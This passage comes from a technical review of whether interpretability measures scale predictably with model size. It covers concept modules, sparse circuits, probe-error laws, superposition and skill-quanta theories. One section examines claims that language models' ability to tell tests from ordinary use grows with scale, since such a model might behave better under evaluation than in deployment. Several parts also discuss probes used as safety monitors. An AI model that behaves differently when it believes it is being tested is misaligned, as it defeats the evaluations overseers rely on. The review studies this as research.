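Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven standard benchmarks, above Llama 2 7B (48.2%) but below Llama 3 8B (60.0%) and OLMo 2 7B (67.3%). According to Guide Labs, the models it compared Steerling with took 2 to 16 times as much compute to train, so the gap isn't due to the concept module alone. The module's share of the parameters falls as models get larger, from about 89% in the company's smallest model to about 4% in Steerling, because the concept library stays the same size while the rest of the model grows.

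Guide Labs trained the models, designed the metrics and ran the evaluations. Outside researchers could check its measurements using only Steerling, but to confirm the trend they would have to compare models of several sizes trained with the same recipe. The most useful tests would be ones the training doesn't target, such as RAVEL and concept swaps.

### Models with mostly zero weights

OpenAI trained its weight-sparse transformers (2025) by forcing most of the weights to zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. For a simple task, the researchers then removed every part that the model could do without. The remaining circuit is small enough for a person to trace from input to output, and it often contains neurons that correspond to recognisable concepts.

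Making the weights sparser gave simpler circuits but less capable models. Larger models improved this trade-off. To use invented numbers, a small model might need a circuit of 200 connections for a task, while a larger, equally capable model needs only 100. Larger models aren't always easier to understand, though, because a developer can use the better trade-off to get simpler circuits, more capability or some of both. If the developer pursues only capability, the circuits may be as complex as before.

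The researchers also say that keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters remains a challenge. Steerling is roughly a hundred times larger or more, but its concept module explains only the last step of each prediction. For simple tasks, the sparse models allow an explanation of the steps in between. The sparse-model result concerns the length of explanations, while the Guide Labs metrics mostly concern detection and separation, so neither result confirms the other.

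## When a trend in interpretability counts as a scaling law

Guide Labs calls its fitted curves scaling laws, and other papers use the term for trends in probe error, steering and evaluation awareness. Of these, only the probe error trend has repeatedly predicted results for larger models left out of the fit, and those models were only two to three times as large as the largest one included.

### Five conditions

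The metric has to measure the same thing at every model size. The error of a dictionary with a fixed number of entries fails this requirement because the dictionary covers less of a larger model. Researchers can check whether a procedure itself creates a trend by running it on untrained networks. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) does this for "Rosetta neurons", which respond similarly in separately trained networks. The number of Rosetta neurons follows a power law as trained networks get larger, but shows no systematic trend in untrained ones.

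The fit also needs more model sizes than the formula has adjustable constants, all trained with the same recipe. With too few sizes, a curve can pass through the data even if its shape is wrong.

The formula needs justification from theory or from a comparison with alternatives. Wu and Wei tried six functions to describe how probe error falls as labels are added. With one constant per model, the best function typically differed from the measurements by 0.017 and the next best by 0.028.

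Researchers should state the uncertainty of the fit. Wu and Wei's exponent for Qwen2.5 is 0.22, with a standard error of 0.02. Within two standard errors, a tenfold increase in parameters multiplies the probe error by between 0.55 and 0.66. This range assumes that the error follows a power law, so it leaves out the uncertainty about the shape of the curve.

Finally, the formula has to predict a larger model correctly. Wu and Wei recorded each prediction before they measured the model. The power law came within 0.02 of the measured error in 72% of predictions, compared with 54% for a straight line through the two largest models in the fit. The power law therefore helps, but much of its success comes from predicting only one size ahead. Predictions also improved when the fit included more sizes. On Qwen2.5, 7 of 12 were within 0.02 with three sizes, and 10 of 12 with six.

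### Why loss meets the conditions more easily

Researchers can measure loss without an interpretability tool. Every model in a family can predict the same text, and averaging over millions of tokens leaves little random error. Loss also has no upper limit, and training reduces it directly. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) and Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) established the best-known scaling laws for loss, and both groups checked their fits on larger models that they had left out of the fitting.

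Even loss doesn't always follow a power law. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured the loss of seven Pythia models. The six smallest followed a power law, but the largest, with 6.4 billion non-embedding parameters, did not, and they excluded it from the fit.

A rising power law fitted to a success rate eventually predicts values above 100%. If swaps succeed 40% of the time at 1 billion parameters and 60% at 8 billion, a power law gives 90% at 64 billion and an impossible 135% at 512 billion. Fitting the failure rate instead gives 60%, 40%, 27% and 18%, or 82% success at the largest size. Wu and Wei fitted probe error for a similar reason. Their results seem to level off near 1 when plotted as AUROC, while the error continues to fall along a straight line on logarithmic axes.

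Success rates also depend on the tool, whose quality can vary with model size, and on the task. If a task is easy for every model, there is no trend to fit. Wu and Wei built their own datasets because, on many public safety datasets, either probes scored almost perfectly with only 32 labels or the labels ran out before performance levelled off.

### Three curves through the same points

Suppose a steering vector changes the refusal rate by 30 points at 7 billion parameters, 25 at 13 billion and 12 at 70 billion. These numbers are invented. With N in billions of parameters, three formulas describe them well:

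- power law: 68 × N^(−0.41)
- exponential: 31.5 × e^(−0.0139N)
- exponential with a floor: 11.3 + 26.9 × e^(−0.052N)

| Parameters | Measured effect | Power law | Exponential | Exponential with a floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 30 | 31 | 29 | 30 |
| 13 billion | 25 | 24 | 26 | 25 |
| 70 billion | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 200 billion | not tested | 8 | 2 | 11 |
| 700 billion | not tested | 5 | almost 0 | 11 |

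If each measurement could be off by two points, we can't tell from the data which formula is right. The version with a floor fits all three measurements exactly, but it has three adjustable constants. Ali and colleagues used the same form for the three Llama 2 models.

The predictions differ because a power law depends on the ratio between model sizes and an exponential depends on the difference. In the power law, every tenfold increase in parameters cuts the effect by about 60%. In the exponential without a floor, every additional 50 billion parameters halves it. Going from 70 to 700 billion parameters is a single tenfold increase, but it halves the effect more than twelve times under the exponential. There is no obvious reason why 50 billion extra parameters should halve the effect in a model with 600 billion just as they do in one with 70 billion, so the exponential would need a theoretical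 argument to support it.

Testing another model between the existing sizes would do little to distinguish the three formulas, which give 17, 21 and 17 points at 30 billion parameters. At 200 billion they give 8, 2 and 11, so even a rough measurement there could rule out at least one of them.

### The evaluation-awareness law

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use. It matters for safety because a model that recognises a test might behave better during the test than afterwards. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) claim that this ability follows a power law in model size and that the law can help forecast deceptive behaviour in larger models.

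They built a difference-of-means probe for every layer from 203 pairs of prompts. In one pair, for example, both prompts ask whether the model is being evaluated, but one gives the answer "yes" and the other "no". They then applied each probe to 400 other prompts, some from tests and some resembling normal requests, and averaged its output over the tokens of each prompt. A model's score is the largest distance, across layers, between the probe's AUROC and the chance level of 0.5.

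The paper reports 15 models from four families, with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, but it excludes the Qwen family from the main analysis and lists only ten other models. Of these, five are Gemma 3, two are Llama 3.1, two are Phi-3 and one is GPT-OSS. The main plot shows scores rising with size along a smoothed line, but the paper gives no formula, exponent or error range for the power law.

The metric also causes problems. It can't exceed 0.5, so a score of 0.2 at 1 billion parameters would reach the maximum at about 98 billion if it grew as N^0.2. It treats an AUROC of 0.3 like one of 0.7, although 0.3 is worse than chance. It also depends on the prompt format. When Chaudhary and colleagues tried three chat templates on GPT-OSS 20B, the default template gave a much higher score than the other two.

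Excluding Qwen is a more serious problem, because its scores did not rise with size. The paper justifies the exclusion by citing unusual patterns across layers and earlier reports that Qwen models had seen benchmark questions during training. But those reports concerned other benchmarks, and leaving out a model family that doesn't follow a trend makes the trend look more general than it is.

*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) tested the claim with closely related methods on 11 models, including six sizes of Qwen 2.5.

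| Family | Parameters (billions) | Best AUROC at each size |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32 | 0.71, 0.79, 0.79, 0.69, 0.75, 0.73 |
| Gemma 2 | 2, 9, 27 | 0.76, 0.66, 0.59 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1, 3 | 0.87, 0.69 |

The score doesn't rise steadily with model size in any family, and in Gemma 2 it falls with each increase in size. With 200 prompts of each kind, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.75 is about 0.024, so random variation in the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain the drop between the 3B and 7B Qwen models. Manek also asked the models directly whether each prompt came from a test. Gemma 2's accuracy fell from 77% at 2B to 51% at 27B, which is close to guessing.

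Two checks showed no sign that the models had memorised the benchmark. The models couldn't complete its prompts from the first 60% of the text, and they predicted its prompts less well than similar ones from the same collection. This weakens the case for excluding Qwen, although the models may still have been trained on text about AI evaluations in general.

The best layer also moved, from about 96% of the way through the 1.5B and 3B Qwen models to within the first 3% of the layers at 14B and 32B. Manek suggests that larger models may represent the type of prompt more abstractly and earlier. But the first layers have done little processing, so the probe might instead be detecting the prompts' wording. If so, the best-layer score measures different things at different sizes.

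Manek tested newer or older versions of the original families, none larger than 32 billion parameters. The trend might still hold among the ten models in the 2025 paper, but it isn't a general law. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) still cites the apparent growth with model size and reports AUROCs above 0.7 in six models from four families. Those AUROCs support the claim that models represent the distinction, but not the claim that the signal grows as a power law.

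### How overlapping features could explain loss

A theory of why loss falls with size might justify a formula for interpretability as well. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore (2025) trace the power law for loss to overlap between features. Their toy network compresses the strengths of n features, listed in x, into m numbers and then tries to rebuild them:

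h = Wᵀx, y = ReLU(Wh + b).

Row i of W is the direction of feature i, b is a set of adjustable constants, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The loss is the squared difference between y and x. Changing a training setting that shrinks the rows of W or pushes their lengths towards 1 controls how many features the network represents.

With weak superposition, the network represents roughly the m most common features and drops the rest. The loss is proportional to the total frequency of the dropped features. If the frequency of feature i falls as i^(−a), with a above 1, this total falls as m^(−(a−1)). In this case, loss follows a power law only because the feature frequencies do.

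With strong superposition, the network represents every feature, but the directions overlap. When feature j is present, it causes a false reading of w_i·w_j for feature i, which adds about (w_i·w_j)² to the loss. The average squared overlap is about 1/m, as it is for the random directions in the argument from room, so the loss also falls as 1/m. In the toy networks, the loss fell this way with 10,240 features and three different patterns of declining feature frequency. The exponent changes only if frequencies fall steeply enough that the rare, heavily overlapping features account for most of the loss.

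Liu, Liu and Gore then examined four families of language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and its row in the output matrix as the feature's direction. The average squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m. They also fitted the models' loss as

loss = C / m^0.91 + constant,

with an uncertainty of 0.04 on the exponent. The constant depends on the model family and the test text.

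The exponent is close to the predicted 1, but other mechanisms could also produce it. One earlier theory predicts that loss falls as 1/m because a wider network has more components doing the same job, and their random errors average out. In that case, greater width would add redundancy without reducing overlap. Shi and colleagues point out that the measurements support an interpretation of the output matrix but don't identify what reduces loss in the rest of the network.

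The theory supports the argument that wider models have more room for concepts. The toy networks could also give nearly perpendicular directions to about m²/2 features, where m is the network's width. That is 131,000 features at width 512 and 34 million at width 8,192, so a wider model might represent many more rare concepts clearly. But adding layers has no such effect, and Liu, Liu and Gore note that models between 70 and 700 billion parameters seem to have grown mainly in depth.

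Better performance can also come with more superposition. Among toy networks of the same width, those with stronger superposition had lower loss. Liu, Liu and Gore therefore suggest encouraging superposition so that small models can match larger ones. A developer who followed this advice might get a better model whose concepts are no easier to separate.

### How many small skills could produce a smooth curve

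Michaud and colleagues explain the power law without any reference to overlap. They suppose that a model learns separate pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta, which it either has or lacks. It learns the most frequently useful ones first. If the kth skill helps with a share of predictions proportional to k^(−(α+1)), adding up the skills still missing after the first n gives

loss = floor + constant × n^(−α).

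If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the number of skills learned, n, grows in proportion to model size, and loss follows a power law in parameters with exponent α. If learning a skill instead requires a minimum number of examples, loss follows a power law in training data with the smaller exponent α/(α + 1).

They built an artificial task with 500 problems, each requiring its own skill, to show the mechanism. Each input specifies one problem and contains 100 bits, and the network must say whether the sum of the three bits assigned to that problem is odd or even. Some problems occur much more often than others. As networks grew, they learned individual problems abruptly at different sizes, but average loss fell smoothly.

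Real language models fit this picture less clearly. In the Pythia models, the loss on some tokens dropped suddenly at one size, but on most it fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that predicting such tokens draws on many skills. They acknowledge that a gradual process might explain the data more simply, and that some sudden drops could be noise from single training runs.

They also tried to find the skills by grouping 10,000 predictions of the smallest Pythia model according to which weights would need to change to improve them. Many groups had an obvious theme, such as continuing a numbered list. If the theory is right, group sizes should fall with rank as a power law with exponent −1.08. They measured −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, so the result is compatible with the theory but is not a strong test of it. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the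 theory predicts the exponent for parameters well but usually underestimates the one for training steps.

If the theory holds, researchers could understand a network by listing its skills. Skills found in a small model should recur in a larger one, so researchers would only need to add to the list. But the number of skills to explain would grow in proportion to the number of parameters. The average success rate of an intervention might then rise smoothly with model size, even though each skill becomes available only above its own threshold size. A forecast of the average would not show whether researchers could change a particular concept.

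The two theories also show how much an exponent depends on the formula. Michaud and colleagues fitted the loss itself and found an exponent of 0.083 for parameters, so halving the loss takes about 4,200 times as many parameters. Liu, Liu and Gore subtracted a constant from the loss before fitting. They estimate that parameters grow as m^2.52, so their width exponent corresponds to about 0.36 for parameters, and halving the part of the loss above the constant takes about seven times as many parameters. Both analyses include Pythia models, and much of the difference probably comes from the constant.

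### Whether lower overlap makes interventions easier

Even if concepts overlap less in wider models, interventions may not become easier. The overlaps measured in language models are between tokens in the output matrix, but researchers usually steer in the middle layers. Later layers can also amplify small overlaps. Suppose adding one unit of "French" raises the reading for formality by 0.10 in a small model and by 0.05 in a large one. If each unit of that reading raises the formality of the output by one unit in the small model and by four in the large one, the side effect grows from 0.10 to 0.20 even though the overlap halves.

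*The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) similarly notes that dictionaries don't directly describe how a model's output responds to changes in its input, and instead measures the overlap between these responses across the whole network. Measuring overlap this way for concept directions at several model sizes would predict side effects better than cosines do.

Redundancy can also weaken an intervention without increasing overlap. If a larger model stores "French" along two perpendicular directions and later layers average them, steering along one direction has half the effect.

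A probe may also read a concept that the model doesn't use. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Hänni and colleagues (2024) about random single-layer networks, which haven't been trained to compute combinations of features. For any two input features, a suitable linear readout of the activations can still tell whether both are present, with an error that shrinks roughly as 1/√m, where m is the network's width. Greater width can therefore make a concept more readable even when changing it would not affect the output.

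The quantization theory doesn't settle the question either. A separate skill might be easy to switch off, but the theory doesn't specify where the network stores it or whether it shares parts with other skills. Michaud and colleagues also note that skills may depend on one another, in which case changing one could disrupt several others.

### How the main fitted trends compare

| Trend | Metric | Sizes from one recipe | Formula and uncertainty | Prediction for a larger model |
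|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe error (Wu and Wei) | Same test at every size, but affected by the model's knowledge | Seven in Qwen2.5, two to four in other families | Power law, with a standard error for the exponent | Within 0.02 in 72% of cases |
| Evaluation awareness (Chaudhary and colleagues) | Bounded score from the best layer | Five in Gemma 3, at most two in other families | No formula or uncertainty given | None; Manek found no common trend |
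| Steering effect in Llama 2 (Ali and colleagues) | Percentage points, dependent on the vector's length | Three | Three constants for three sizes | None |
| Concept metrics (Guide Labs) | Same concept library, but one metric may fall with width alone | Several small models | Power law with a floor or ceiling, in some cases very uncertain | Three of four close and one better than predicted, but with a changed recipe |
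| Dictionary error in GPT-4 (Gao and colleagues) | Same model throughout | One model | Formula for dictionary size, not model size | Not applicable |

The probe-error law comes closest to meeting all five conditions. However, Wu and Wei fitted it mainly to models without chat training, while safety monitors usually read chat-trained models. In a smaller test on the chat versions of Qwen2.5, the error was lower at every size and the exponent was 0.30 instead of 0.27. For mixture-of-experts models, it isn't clear whether the formula should use total or active parameters. Probe error also falls during pretraining, so a fuller law would need to include the number of training tokens.
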